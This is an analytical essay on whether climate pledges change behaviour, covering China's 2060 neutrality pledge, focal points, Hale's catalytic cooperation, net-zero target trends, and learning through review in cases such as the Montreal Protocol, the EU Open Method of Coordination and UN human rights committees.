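If emissions stay below their 2024 level, China will have kept its promise to peak before 2030 several years early. However, the recent falls owe a lot to a war and a shrinking construction industry, neither of which is related to the pledge. Myllyvirta told AFP that he expects oil use to rebound somewhat if prices come down, though he thinks it had probably peaked before the war (Arab News, *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war*, 2026). Electric vehicles and clean power may keep emissions falling, but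 it is harder to say whether the pledge deserves credit for them.

### Three explanations

China's climate policy since 2020 has at least three possible explanations. The pledge may have caused the policies. Other aims, such as industrial strategy, energy security and cleaner air, may have caused both the policies and the pledge. Or China may already have been on this course, with the pledge changing only the timing and the order of priorities. Each explanation predicts something different about the periods before and after China made the pledge in September 2020.

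| Explanation | Policy documents | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge caused the policies | Few similar policies before, much stricter targets soon after | Clean energy turns up after the speech and new coal plants decline |
| Other aims caused both | Similar policies well before, and strict rules mainly where they help industry or security | Clean energy follows costs and subsidies, and coal plants continue |
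| The pledge changed the timing | Old policies revived, speeded up or reorganized around the pledge | Some projects start earlier, but the overall course stays similar |

The documents don't support the idea that the pledge caused the policies. China has had carbon intensity targets since the Copenhagen conference in 2009 and began subsidizing electric cars the same year. Six months after the speech, the government set a target of an 18 percent cut in carbon intensity for 2021–25, the same as for 2016–20, and the next target was lower.

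Investment did not turn up straight away either. These are rounded figures from the National Energy Administration for wind and solar capacity added each year:

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW added | 68 | 65 | 56 | 120 | 102 | 125 | 293 | 357 |

The jump in 2020 came mostly from developers hurrying to connect onshore wind farms before a subsidy ended that December. Additions then stayed at about the same level for two years and more than doubled in 2023, when solar panels became much cheaper. The pledge may have had a delayed effect. In an October 2021 speech, Xi presented the "1+N" system as a way to reach the climate goals and announced the first 100 GW of huge wind and solar projects in the desert. Myllyvirta and Schäpe consider these projects a key driver of growth since then.

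Industrial strategy and energy security explain much of the rest. Asia Society (2024) identifies catching up in green technology and reducing dependence on imported energy as the two most important goals of China's industrial policy. Both are reasons to build solar farms and electric cars, but energy security is also a reason to keep building coal plants, since China has plenty of coal. This would explain why the government supports clean energy generously but avoids firm limits on fossil fuels. Air quality explains less, because filters on coal plants can remove most of the soot and sulphur without reducing carbon dioxide, as Xie told Bloomberg.

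None of these aims required a promise of carbon neutrality by 2060, though, and state media had hardly mentioned the idea before the speech. The aims also don't explain why so many plans cite the goal or the decision to grade provincial leaders on NDC targets, and they are hard to reconcile with investors' reaction. *Are state-owned enterprises more responsible for carbon neutrality?* is an event study, which compares share prices around an announcement with how they would normally have moved. It found a significantly negative reaction to the speech across 2,792 listed Chinese companies. Investors apparently had not expected the pledge and thought it would cost companies money. But they may have been learning about plans the leadership already had, and their fears may have been wrong.

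The evidence best fits the idea that the pledge changed the timing of climate policy. The carbon market, which had been under discussion for years, opened within ten months of the pledge, carbon targets replaced energy targets, and provinces had to write plans for peaking emissions. These steps changed how the government works, but their effect on emissions is much less certain because the targets officials had to meet were hardly stricter than before.

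The promise also depends on the leadership's continued interest. In April 2021 Xi told foreign leaders that China would reduce its coal use during 2026–30, but the energy plans published in 2026 aim only for a plateau. By mid-2026, 204 GW of coal plants were under construction. Xi had said in July 2023 that China alone would decide the path and pace towards its climate goals. Since the same leaders made the coal promise and relaxed it, no official had a reason to object. Coal use is one of the five indicators on which a province can fail under the new grading system, so the system could make up for some of the lost ambition if Beijing sets the provincial limits low enough.

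## Shared targets that coordinate expectations

In October 2020, the month after Xi's speech, the leaders of Japan and South Korea promised carbon neutrality by 2050. They may have been planning to do so anyway. But together the three pledges gave carmakers and solar manufacturers a reason to expect bigger markets, and manufacturers that expect this build bigger factories and can then sell at lower prices. A shared target might therefore change behaviour even if no campaigner, court or official enforces it, because governments and companies act on what they expect others to do.

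### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York but had no way to agree on a place or time. Most of his small sample, from around New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose these because they expected the other person to choose them too, and to expect the same of them. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. It has to be conspicuous and, ideally, unique. When he gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones.

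A focal point can also settle a mild conflict. In another of Schelling's games, two players won money only if they both named the same side of a coin. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of 22 people playing A, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 playing B. Those 15 settled for the smaller prize to avoid winning nothing.

These games have more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) gives an example in which two people can each be friendly or aggressive. One player's payoffs are below, and the other's are the same.

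| | The other is friendly | The other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 40 | 20 |

If both sides expect friendliness, each gets 50 and would get only 40 by turning aggressive. If both expect aggression, each gets 20, and neither switches because it would get nothing by being friendly alone. Someone they both trust can move them to the better outcome just by getting each to expect friendliness from the other.

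If the 40 is changed to 60, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. Each player then does better by being aggressive, getting 60 rather than 50 if the other is friendly and 20 rather than 0 if the other is aggressive. An announcement no longer helps, because a player who believes that the other will be friendly gains 10 by being aggressive. As Myerson puts it, "rational deviations" undermine any plan that is not an equilibrium.

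A shared climate target can therefore coordinate governments only if climate policy resembles the first version of the game. Keohane and Victor (2016), like Keohane and Oppenheimer, think it resembles the second, and they call its incentive structure "malign".

### Hale's catalytic cooperation

The Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, argues that this describes only part of the problem. In the standard model, what a government gains by acting is

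gain = v[P(A)] − c

Here A is everyone's combined action, P(A) is the public good it produces, here a safer climate for everyone, v is how much the government values that good, and c is the cost of its own contribution. Most countries are too small for their own contribution to improve the climate by enough to cover c. Hale adds b, the private benefit of acting:

gain = v[P(A)] − c + b

The private benefit can include cleaner air, less imported fuel, new industries and the votes of people who care about the climate. Governments' circumstances also differ. Sweden and Costa Rica have rivers that make clean electricity cheap, and small island states face ruin if the sea rises. So a few governments will act whatever the others do. Their action then lowers c for everyone else, as manufacturers learn to make clean technology more cheaply, and can raise b and v. For example, an electric car is more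 useful in a country with plenty of chargers, and companies that sell clean technology lobby for more of it. Hale calls these effects increasing returns. If they are strong enough, governments reach a tipping point after which acting is worthwhile whatever the others do.

In Hale's theory, the main obstacle is getting enough governments to start, rather than stopping them from cheating. Self-set pledges help with this because enthusiastic governments can promise a lot, while reluctant ones can promise a little and revise it later. Hale also thinks a common goal can serve as a focal point, though he considers it unlikely to sway governments that don't want to cooperate. The working paper attributed these features to climate mitigation in general, but the published version, *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), attributes them to "important elements" of it.

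### An example with ten governments

Suppose ten governments would get private benefits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 from a climate policy. Each acts if its benefit is at least its cost. The cost is 11, minus 1.5 for each other government that acts. For simplicity, the example ignores the benefit of a better climate.

A government acting alone would pay 11, so none does. But suppose that the three with the highest benefits pledge to act together. Each then has two partners and faces a cost of 8, which all three are willing to pay. The rest follow one by one:

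| Government's benefit | Others acting | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 |

A negative cost means that the policy now saves money. The pledge moves the ten governments from an equilibrium in which none of them acts to one in which they all do, without punishing any government or changing what it wants. A pledge by only two governments would fail, because each would face a cost of 9.5 and the one with a benefit of 9 would drop out.

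If each additional government reduces the cost by 0.5 instead of 1.5, the pledge by three governments collapses. They face a cost of 10, so those with benefits of 8 and 9 drop out. The third then faces a cost of 11 alone and drops out too. A bigger pledge also fails. If all ten promised to act, each would face a cost of 6.5, and the six with the lowest benefits would leave. The other four would then face 9.5, three of them would leave, and the last would follow. In this example, a pledge by any number of governments collapses if each additional government reduces the cost by 1 or less. The pledge matters only where one government's action lowers the cost for others by a large enough amount.

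A shared target also makes no difference when one government is willing to act first. An eleventh government with a benefit of 11 would act alone. The government with a benefit of 10 would then face a cost of 9.5 and join, and the others would follow without any pledge. A shared target matters only when returns are strong but no government will act first.

Gaps between governments' benefits can also stop the process. Without the government whose benefit is 7, the next in line has a benefit of 6 and faces a cost of 6.5, so only the original three act. Hale therefore thinks that having many participants helps, and welcomes the Paris Agreement's efforts to bring in cities and companies.

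The example assumes that the three governments believe one another. Benveniste and colleagues doubt that goals create such trust, because a government can endorse an aspiration without giving anything up, and many have done so to deflect criticism or obtain aid. The government with a benefit of 8 only breaks even at first, so even a little doubt about the others would keep it out. The example also ignores the temptation to wait. If governments pay the cost once, when they start, the pioneers pay 8 and the last to join saves 2.5 by waiting. Each would rather let others go first, a form of free-riding that falling costs make worse.

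### The spread of net-zero targets

If shared targets coordinate expectations, they should spread from governments to companies and persist once most actors have them. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counts net-zero and similar targets among governments and the largest listed companies.

| | Targets in 2020 | Targets in 2026 | Number tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 127 | 137 | 198 |
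| States and regions | 73 | 212 | 722 |
| Large cities | 155 | 331 | 1,185 |
| Companies | 417 | 1,246 | 1,957 |

The national targets cover at least 76 percent of global emissions. Most countries in the count already had a target in 2020, and the number of companies with one has tripled since. This timing is consistent with companies following governments, but investors and campaigners were also pressing companies directly in those years. The national total seems generous. The Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026), which uses the same data, lists 35 countries with a target in law, 63 with one in a policy document, 16 with a pledge and 21 that have only proposed or discussed one.

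Governments have converged on the idea of net zero more than on a date. Germany, Britain and China have each chosen a different year. Unlike Schelling's strangers trying to meet in New York, they lose nothing by choosing differently, so the date is not much of a focal point. A manufacturer needs to know roughly how much clean technology governments will buy, and it can learn little about that from a distant date.

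Of the companies with net-zero targets, 78 percent now have a plan for reaching them, but only 11 percent meet all seven of Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria for a sound target. Among the 50 largest listed companies, more have weakened or dropped emissions targets than have strengthened them. Most of these changes date from 2024 or later, and banks and oil and gas companies account for many of them.

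The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement tested whether national targets depend on one another. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), it cut the share of world GDP under national net-zero targets from 93 to 77 percent. If other governments had set their targets because they expected the United States to act, some should have dropped them. Yet 92 percent of the governments and companies tracked kept the same or a similar target over the following year, and national targets are increasingly backed by law or formal policy.

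Hale noticed the same resilience after Donald Trump first announced a withdrawal in 2017, when every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment. He explains that "countries commit to doing what they would do anyway", so one country's failure gives the others no reason to slack. This is a good explanation, but it supports much of the critics' case, because coordination can't explain much about a pledge that doesn't depend on what others do.

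### Investors and share prices

Targets can make clean technology cheaper only if companies and investors believe them. Some evidence suggests that investors pay attention. Chinese share prices fell after Xi's 2020 speech, and *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) reports that managers seem to have talked about environmental issues more in calls with investors after the Paris Agreement, perhaps partly because they expected stricter rules at home. But managers can talk about the environment without investing in clean technology.

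*Green Shields* (2025) reports that around December 2015 the shares of companies with high environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings began to react differently from other shares to unexpected changes in interest rates. In the paper's model, a rise in the proportion of ESG investors from 20 to 35 percent would produce a change of this size. The paper proposes the Paris Agreement as the most likely trigger, but the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates that same month for the first time since 2006, which could easily have caused the shift instead.

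Green bonds, which companies and governments sell to pay for environmental projects, are closer to actual investment. According to *Propensity score with factor loadings* (2025), the market passed $250 billion by 2019 and new issues had grown fivefold since 2016. The market dates from 2007 and was already growing before the Paris Agreement, so these figures don't show how much the agreement added.

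*Policy targets behind green bonds for renewable energy* tests the effect of NDCs more directly. It uses data on $25 billion of bond proceeds to compare how the use of the money changed over time with and without an NDC. It finds that NDCs led to more money for renewable energy, while other policies to support renewables had no significant effect. A non-binding pledge seems unlikely to move investors more than subsidies do, so the result may partly reflect other differences between countries. Almost every government submitted its first NDC within about a year, which leaves few countries without one for comparison.

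Nuzzo and Scheer (2025), in *What makes national climate action investable*, argue that nationally determined contributions (NDCs) influence how much governments spend on clean energy. If so, investors have good reason to read NDCs, but they would be responding to the spending, which a government could do without a pledge.

### Why clean technology became cheaper

The fall in the cost of clean technology is the best evidence for Hale's increasing returns, but much weaker evidence that shared targets coordinate expectations. According to Hale, between 2010 and 2015 solar cells became 75 percent cheaper and wind turbines 30 to 45 percent cheaper. Both declines came before governments could act on the Paris Agreement.

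Hale traces the fall in the cost of wind power to a few early buyers. California led the world in wind power in the 1980s and bought its turbines from Danish companies, which then got their own government interested in wind. Denmark, worried about energy after the oil crisis, introduced generous incentives. Germany overtook California in 1996, and its guaranteed prices for renewable electricity created a large market that Chinese manufacturers later supplied. Between 1970 and 2000, California, Denmark and Germany spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies for wind, while the cost of wind power fell by 85 percent. Solar power followed a similar path. Germany and Italy, which both paid generous subsidies, installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2010 and 2011.

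These places are like the eleventh government in the example. They had their own reasons to start, and their spending made it cheaper for others to follow. Shared targets may have helped somewhat, since in 2009 the European Union gave its members binding renewable energy targets for 2020. But those targets were negotiated obligations, and the German and Danish subsidies predate them.

Hale's history gives the order of events but not how much of the fall in solar costs came from subsidies. Research, cheaper materials and Chinese factories also cut costs, and subsidies paid for some of the research and attracted some of the factories. At least for solar power, the steep fall before 2015 came too early for the Paris Agreement to have caused it.

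For batteries, timing is weaker evidence that targets mattered. According to figures from the insurer Allianz's research arm, published in *Доклад* on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, the cost of installing battery storage fell by 91 percent between 2015 and 2025, while capacity grew from about 2 to 307 gigawatt-hours. These changes came after Paris, but China was already subsidizing electric cars as part of its industrial policy, and makers of phones and laptops had been improving the same kind of battery for years. Climate targets may have added to demand, but batteries had large buyers without them.

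Returns are also much stronger in some industries than in others. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that clean technology is growing quickly only where it already makes economic sense, as with solar power, batteries and electric cars. Heavy industry still relies on carbon prices and other government support. If clean steel costs more to produce and is getting cheaper only slowly, a shared pledge in that industry may collapse, as in the example with a discount of 0.5.

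### Targets that everyone expects governments to miss

Even where returns are strong, a target can coordinate only people who expect others to act on it. Forecasts now make it hard to believe that the 1.5°C goal will be met. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and meeting every target for 2030 and 2035 would lower this only to 2.6°C. A company that built enough factories for a 1.5°C world would be left with too many, and it knows that its competitors and customers have seen the same forecasts.

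The United Nations Environment Programme has given up on keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that temperatures peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century on the best path in the programme's latest assessment, with a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45 percent from their 2025 level by 2035, but would fall only 11 to 15 percent if governments kept all their latest pledges.

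One reply is to change what the goal means. The programme now wants governments to keep the overshoot small and short and then return to 1.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker warns that missing the limit is no excuse for "defeatism". The new goal may be more believable, but it is a worse focal point because it involves a peak, a duration and a final temperature, which makes it more like Schelling's map with many crossroads than the one with a single house. The two organizations already differ on the final temperature, since Climate Action Tracker wants warming back down to about 1.2 to 1.3°C by 2100.

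Another reply is that companies never relied on the temperature goal. A battery maker wants to know how many electric cars people will buy, and national targets, car regulations and its rivals' plans are better guides to that than the global temperature. Most net-zero targets have also remained in place despite the loss of confidence in 1.5°C. This is a reasonable defence of national pledges, though it implies that the global goal does little to coordinate expectations.

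Hale's theory suggests a third reply, that nobody needs a target to choose clean technology once it is cheaper. Solar power and batteries are already cheaper in many places, but carbon removal still needs a push. Returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Unlike a solar farm, a machine that removes carbon dioxide and stores it underground provides no cheap electricity or cleaner air to the country that pays for it. Even if carbon removal became much cheaper, each government would still do better by letting others pay for it.

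## Learning through reporting and review

Denmark and Germany made wind power cheaper for other countries without intending to teach them anything. Advocates of experimentalist governance want governments to learn from one another deliberately, by trying different methods and comparing the results. On this view, even a shallow pledge can change behaviour, because a government that has to report its progress finds out what others have managed and may discover that something it thought impossible is fairly cheap. This can happen without angry voters or ambitious officials, but only if the government uses what it learns.

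### The experimentalist cycle

Charles Sabel, a professor at Columbia Law School, and the social scientist Jonathan Zeitlin described this way of governing in *Learning from Difference* (2008), an article about the European Union. It runs in a cycle:

1. Governments and European institutions agree a broad goal and provisional ways to measure progress towards it.
2. National ministries and local bodies choose their own means.
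3. In return for this freedom they report their results regularly, and peers who have tried other means to the same end review them.
4. Those who set the goal revise it, along with the measures and procedures, in the light of the reviews.

In 2000, for example, an EU directive required member states to bring their rivers and lakes to "good status" by 2015 but left much of the meaning of "good" open. National experts worked it out by comparing similar rivers in different countries. They learned much more about measuring rivers than about cleaning them. By 2021 only about 37 percent of the EU's surface waters had good ecological status, though the figure might have been lower without the directive.

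Sabel and Zeitlin think the cycle suits problems where nobody yet knows the best solution and nobody is powerful enough to impose one. Both conditions hold for much of climate policy. The Paris Agreement has some of the same steps, but governments also choose their own goals, and its rules do not require them to compare methods.

### Penalty defaults

A company that knows a cheap way to stop polluting has a reason to keep quiet, because regulators would require it if they found out. A ministry reporting to other governments may keep quiet for the same reason. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is the penalty default, an outcome so bad for the parties that they prefer to cooperate.

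The term comes from a 1989 article on contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. Under American sales law, a court will not enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. Buyers and sellers don't want that result, so they write the quantity down, and the court doesn't have to guess it.

Suppose that a company could replace a harmful chemical for $30 million. If it admits this, the regulator will make it do so, so silence saves $30 million. Now suppose that the regulator threatens to ban the chemical at once for any company that refuses to share what it knows, and that an unprepared company would lose $50 million. Write c for the cost of cooperating, L for the loss under the default, and p for the probability that the regulator carries out the threat. The company does better to cooperate if

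c ≤ p × L

With these figures, p has to be at least 0.6.

In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a country suffers for breaking its commitment. A penalty default instead falls on those who refuse to take part, so a government can promise something it isn't sure it can do, try, and fail without being punished. But somebody has to be willing to impose the default. The company in the example says nothing if it thinks there is only an even chance of a ban.

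A dispute over tuna fishing shows how a default can work between countries. Fishing boats in the eastern Pacific surround dolphins with their nets because tuna swim underneath, and in 1986 they killed about 133,000 dolphins. The United States later closed its market to tuna from countries whose boats killed too many. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed to limit deaths for each vessel, put an observer on every large boat and retrain captains with poor records. About 3,600 dolphins died in 1993. In *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014), the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, with Keohane and Sabel, treats the American embargo as the penalty default that made this cooperation possible. But the embargo and American canners' refusal to buy tuna caught by surrounding dolphins may have directly caused much of the decline, since deaths had already fallen to about 27,000 in 1991, before the agreement.

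### The Montreal Protocol's technical panels

Experimentalists cite the Montreal Protocol more often than any other case. When governments agreed in 1987 to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), nobody knew whether industry could manage without them. The protocol therefore required experts to reassess the controls at least every four years.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which took its present form in 1990, does its detailed work in committees on particular uses of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and firefighting. Members come from chemical producers, companies that use the chemicals, government agencies and universities, and they serve as individuals rather than as delegates. The chairs come from both rich and developing countries. The committees report which uses can end, how soon, and what substitutes are available, and the parties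 then decide.

Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that companies sent good engineers because they wanted to learn what their competitors were doing. With competitors present, it was harder to claim that a chemical was irreplaceable, since one of them might already have replaced it. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Some found that water or a solvent made from orange peel worked as well, and others changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

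The chemicals used in firefighting looked harder to replace. Halons damage ozone even more than CFCs, but they put out fires without harming people or equipment, and in 1989 members of the halon committee disagreed about whether the world could give them up. But most halon escaped during tests, training and accidental discharges. Once users stopped these losses and recycled the halon already in their equipment, they needed very little new halon. Rich countries stopped producing halons before they stopped producing CFCs.

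The limits for rich countries tightened quickly:

| Chemical | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 50% cut from 1998 | Ban from 2000 | Ban from 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | Ban from 2000 | Ban from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | Ban from 2000 | Ban from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None | Ban from 2005 | Ban from 1996 |
| Methyl bromide | None | None | Freeze from 1995 |

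The protocol makes such revisions easy. If the parties fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all parties without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each government must ratify.

Bans with exemptions worked as penalty defaults. After the deadline, a use was illegal unless a government could show that it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. The committees examined each request. When governments asked to produce halons for essential uses in 1994, the experts concluded that recycled stocks were enough, and the parties approved none of the requests. CFC inhalers for asthma qualified for exemptions for almost twenty years, until manufacturers had replaced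 them.

Farmers got looser terms for methyl bromide, a fumigant that rich countries agreed in 1997 to ban from 2005. They could keep using it if losing it would cause significant market disruption. The United States obtained an exemption of about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, more than a third of its 1991 use, after a dispute that the parties needed an extra meeting to settle. But growers had to justify their requests each year to experts who knew what farmers elsewhere were using. For 2016 the American exemption was less than 250 tonnes.

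Learning is hard to separate from the new science and American commercial interests that Benveniste and colleagues point to. Bad news about the ozone layer gave governments a reason to cut CFCs faster, but it did not show whether faster cuts were feasible. The panel concluded in its first assessment, in 1989, that industry could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000, and the following year the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a ban. That sequence is fairly strong evidence that the experts made a difference.

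Even here, reporting can miss cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists used air samples to show that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

### Why Paris works differently

Sabel and the political scientist David Victor build on this case in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). They argue that the ozone problem looks easy now because the committees solved it for one use of the chemicals at a time, with a ban approaching. They reject the usual view that it was simply easier than climate change. They also argue that the 1987 targets mattered less than the process that kept revising them.

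Sabel and Victor think the Paris review largely lacks this process. Almost 200 governments make its rules by consensus, so reluctant ones can keep the review superficial. An NDC usually covers a whole economy, which is too broad for reviewers to discuss how to make steel or cement without coal. A government that contributes little also faces no penalty. They would rather have small groups of willing governments and companies experiment in one industry at a time, then use market access and regulation to bring in the rest. The Paris Agreement would mainly give this work legitimacy and spread the results.

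An obvious objection to comparing CFCs with fossil fuels is that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and some of them could sell the substitutes, while a coal company usually can't switch to solar panels. Sabel and Victor have a partial answer, because the committees dealt mostly with the many thousands of businesses that used the chemicals, which had no such advantage. It is less clear who would impose a default on large emitters. Banning trade in CFCs cost countries very little, but refusing to buy goods made with fossil fuels would cost them a great deal.

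The European Union has created something like a penalty default for a few industries. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel, cement and aluminium. Importers who can't document the actual emissions must use a default figure, based on the exporting country's average plus a mark-up. A relatively clean foreign steelworks therefore gains by measuring its emissions and having them checked. The charge has no such effect on a steelworks that sells only at home.

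### The first Paris transparency reports

Governments had until 31 December 2024 to submit their first biennial transparency reports, though the poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. Roughly half of the parties had filed one by early 2025. Rich countries must report the aid they have given, as well as their emissions and progress towards their NDCs.

The rules for this process, which governments agreed in 2018, forbid the expert reviewers to judge whether an NDC is adequate or appropriate, or whether a country's domestic policies are adequate. Reviewers can tell a government that its methane figures are incomplete, but not that its neighbour plugs gas leaks more cheaply and that it should try harder. The halon committee would have achieved little under such rules. Romain Weikmans, Harro van Asselt and Timmons Roberts argued in *Transparency requirements under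 the Paris Agreement* (2020), before any government had filed a report, that the system was unlikely to make NDCs more ambitious.

The reports may still teach governments about their own emissions. Under the older rules, developing countries reported rarely and irregularly, and China had published inventories for only a few separate years since 1994. To produce a regular series, a ministry has to train staff and collect data from industries it may never have measured. A government that wants to cut emissions can use these skills, and campaigners and courts can use the data. Only one round of reports is complete and the second is due at the end of 2026, so it is too early to look for an effect on policy.

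The American case shows that a good report does not guarantee that a country will stay in the Paris Agreement. The Biden administration submitted a detailed report in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal.

### The Open Method of Coordination

The EU has much longer experience with a review that has no default behind it. In the late 1990s its governments wanted to cooperate on jobs and welfare without giving up power over them. They began with employment in 1997, and in 2000 they named the approach the Open Method of Coordination and extended it to other fields, including poverty and later pensions. Governments agreed guidelines and indicators, wrote national plans, and questioned one another's officials about the results, but a government that ignored the advice faced only mild embarrassment.

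They also set targets for 2010, and the EU's current members apart from Croatia, together with Britain, missed all three:

| Share of people in work | Target for 2010 | Result in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–64 | 70% | 64% |
| Women aged 15–64 | 60% | 58% |
| Aged 55–64 | 50% | 46% |

The employment figures do not show whether the pledges changed what governments did, because the 2008 financial crisis destroyed millions of jobs. The share of older people in work had risen by about nine percentage points since 2000, but several governments were raising pension ages for budgetary reasons.

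Evaluations disagree about whether the reviews changed national policy. Zeitlin and Philippe Pochet's *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005), a collection of studies by researchers in several countries, found some influence. Governments paid more attention to childcare, training and social exclusion, and ministries that had rarely worked together had to write a joint plan. However, the studies found few cases of one country directly copying another's policy. A group led by the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok was harsher, concluding in its 2004 report to EU leaders that the method had fallen far short of expectations because little happens when governments don't take the comparison seriously.

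Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Those who interview officials find new phrases, new statistics and new committees, while those who look for laws that a government would not otherwise have passed find very few. In the Zeitlin and Pochet volume, Christine Erhel, Lou Mandin and Bruno Palier found a "leverage effect" in France, where reformers cited European guidelines to support changes they already wanted. If this helped the reformers win, the guidelines did have an effect, but through domestic mobilization rather than learning.

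### Reporting to human rights committees

Human rights reviews have even weaker enforcement, but there is better statistical evidence that they help. Governments that ratify the main United Nations human rights treaties must report every few years to a committee of independent experts. The committee questions a delegation in Geneva, often using "shadow reports" that give campaigners' own version of events. It then publishes recommendations and asks about them at the next review. Many governments report late, and critics have long called the procedure useless.

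The political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons collected the history of these reports to test the criticism. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, they used reports submitted to the Committee Against Torture and found that taking part in the process was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment. They also found that reviews drew shadow reports, press coverage and debate in legislatures. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), they examined the cumulative effect of repeated reviews under the convention on discrimination against women and found it to be positive. Their theory was that a committee can do more when it returns to the same questions.

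Their third article deals with how this might happen. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, documented four channels across treaties, countries and years:

- **Elite socialization.** Officials discuss their country's record with experts, repeatedly and usually politely, and some come to accept the committee's standards.
- **Learning and capacity building.** Writing a report makes ministries collect data and work together, and the committee passes on methods that have worked elsewhere.
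- **Domestic mobilization.** Campaigners, journalists and members of parliament use the review to put pressure on the government.
- **Law development.** Committees spell out what vague treaty language requires, and judges and legislators can use their interpretations.

This is good evidence that all four channels exist, but weaker evidence about which of them reduces abuse. The association between reporting and lower abuse may also reflect how effective a government is. Earlier research that Creamer and Simmons cite found that effective governments are much more likely to submit their reports, and a government that can submit a report on time may also be better able to control its police. Following countries over repeated reviews helps, but not if a government becomes more competent during those years, since that competence would lead it to both report more and torture less.

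In a 2014 study of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, Jasper Krommendijk found that committee recommendations mattered when domestic groups, such as a coalition of Dutch children's charities, lobbied for them and parliaments took them up. He also found that officials seldom changed policy because a committee had persuaded them, which suggests that the recommendations worked through mobilization rather than learning.

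De Búrca thinks it is a mistake to separate the channels in this way. According to NYU Law, she objects to seeing human rights either as something large organizations impose from above or as a purely grassroots cause. She is more interested in the "vast iterative middle", where activists, governments, courts and international bodies argue with one another over many years. In her account, the treaties work as an experimentalist regime in which governments choose how to meet broad goals, and reviews involving outsiders lead the committees to revise what those goals mean.

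The clearest example of such a revision concerns violence against women. The 1979 convention on discrimination hardly touches on it. Women's groups campaigned on the issue through the 1980s, and in 1992 the committee declared such violence a form of discrimination, which meant governments had to report on it.

Albania shows how difficult it is to credit the reporting process with a result. Around 2011, children's groups interviewed children, held workshops and sent the committee on children's rights their own reports on child labour, violence and juvenile justice. In 2017 Albania passed new laws on child protection and juvenile justice. But by then it was a candidate to join the EU, which was demanding legal reforms. The groups' reports may have shaped the content of the laws, and the wish to join the EU may explain why the government passed them.

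### Governments that don't want to learn

A sceptic would say that learning helps only governments that already want the goal or fear what will happen if they refuse. In terms of Hale's model, learning lowers c, the cost of acting, or corrects a government's overestimate of it. That won't lead a government to act if it gains nothing from the goal, unless the new method saves money.

Torture fits the objection well, because a government that beats prisoners to stay in power does not need a committee's advice on how to stop. But a government that wants to stop may well need to learn how to record arrests, train police officers and inspect cells, and the reports to Geneva may do the most good in such cases.

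Methyl bromide allows something closer to a test, because the ban on it left out fumigation for quarantine and just before shipping. The same committee advises on alternatives for these uses, but governments face no deadline for adopting them. Exempted farm use in rich countries almost disappeared within about a decade, while quarantine and pre-shipment use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The comparison isn't perfect, since countries that import fruit or timber often insist on methyl bromide to kill pests, and an exporter can't change that alone. Still, expert advice worked much better where a ban backed it.

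Even a government that wants to meet a goal and fears the consequences of missing it may lack the means. Russia and several of its neighbours announced in 1995 that they could not stop making and using CFCs on time. The Russian government knew about the substitutes and risked losing trade with other parties, but it was nearly bankrupt. It closed its last CFC plants in 2000, after foreign donors had paid for much of the work.

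The objection overlooks that learning can change who wants the goal. An electronics company that has paid to replace a solvent would like its competitors to have to do the same, and a company that has found a cheaper method may want to sell it. As the committees' work spread, more of the companies advising governments had already given up the chemicals. A government that had opposed a ban on behalf of its industry could then find that much of the industry no longer objected.

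## Governments that come to accept the norm

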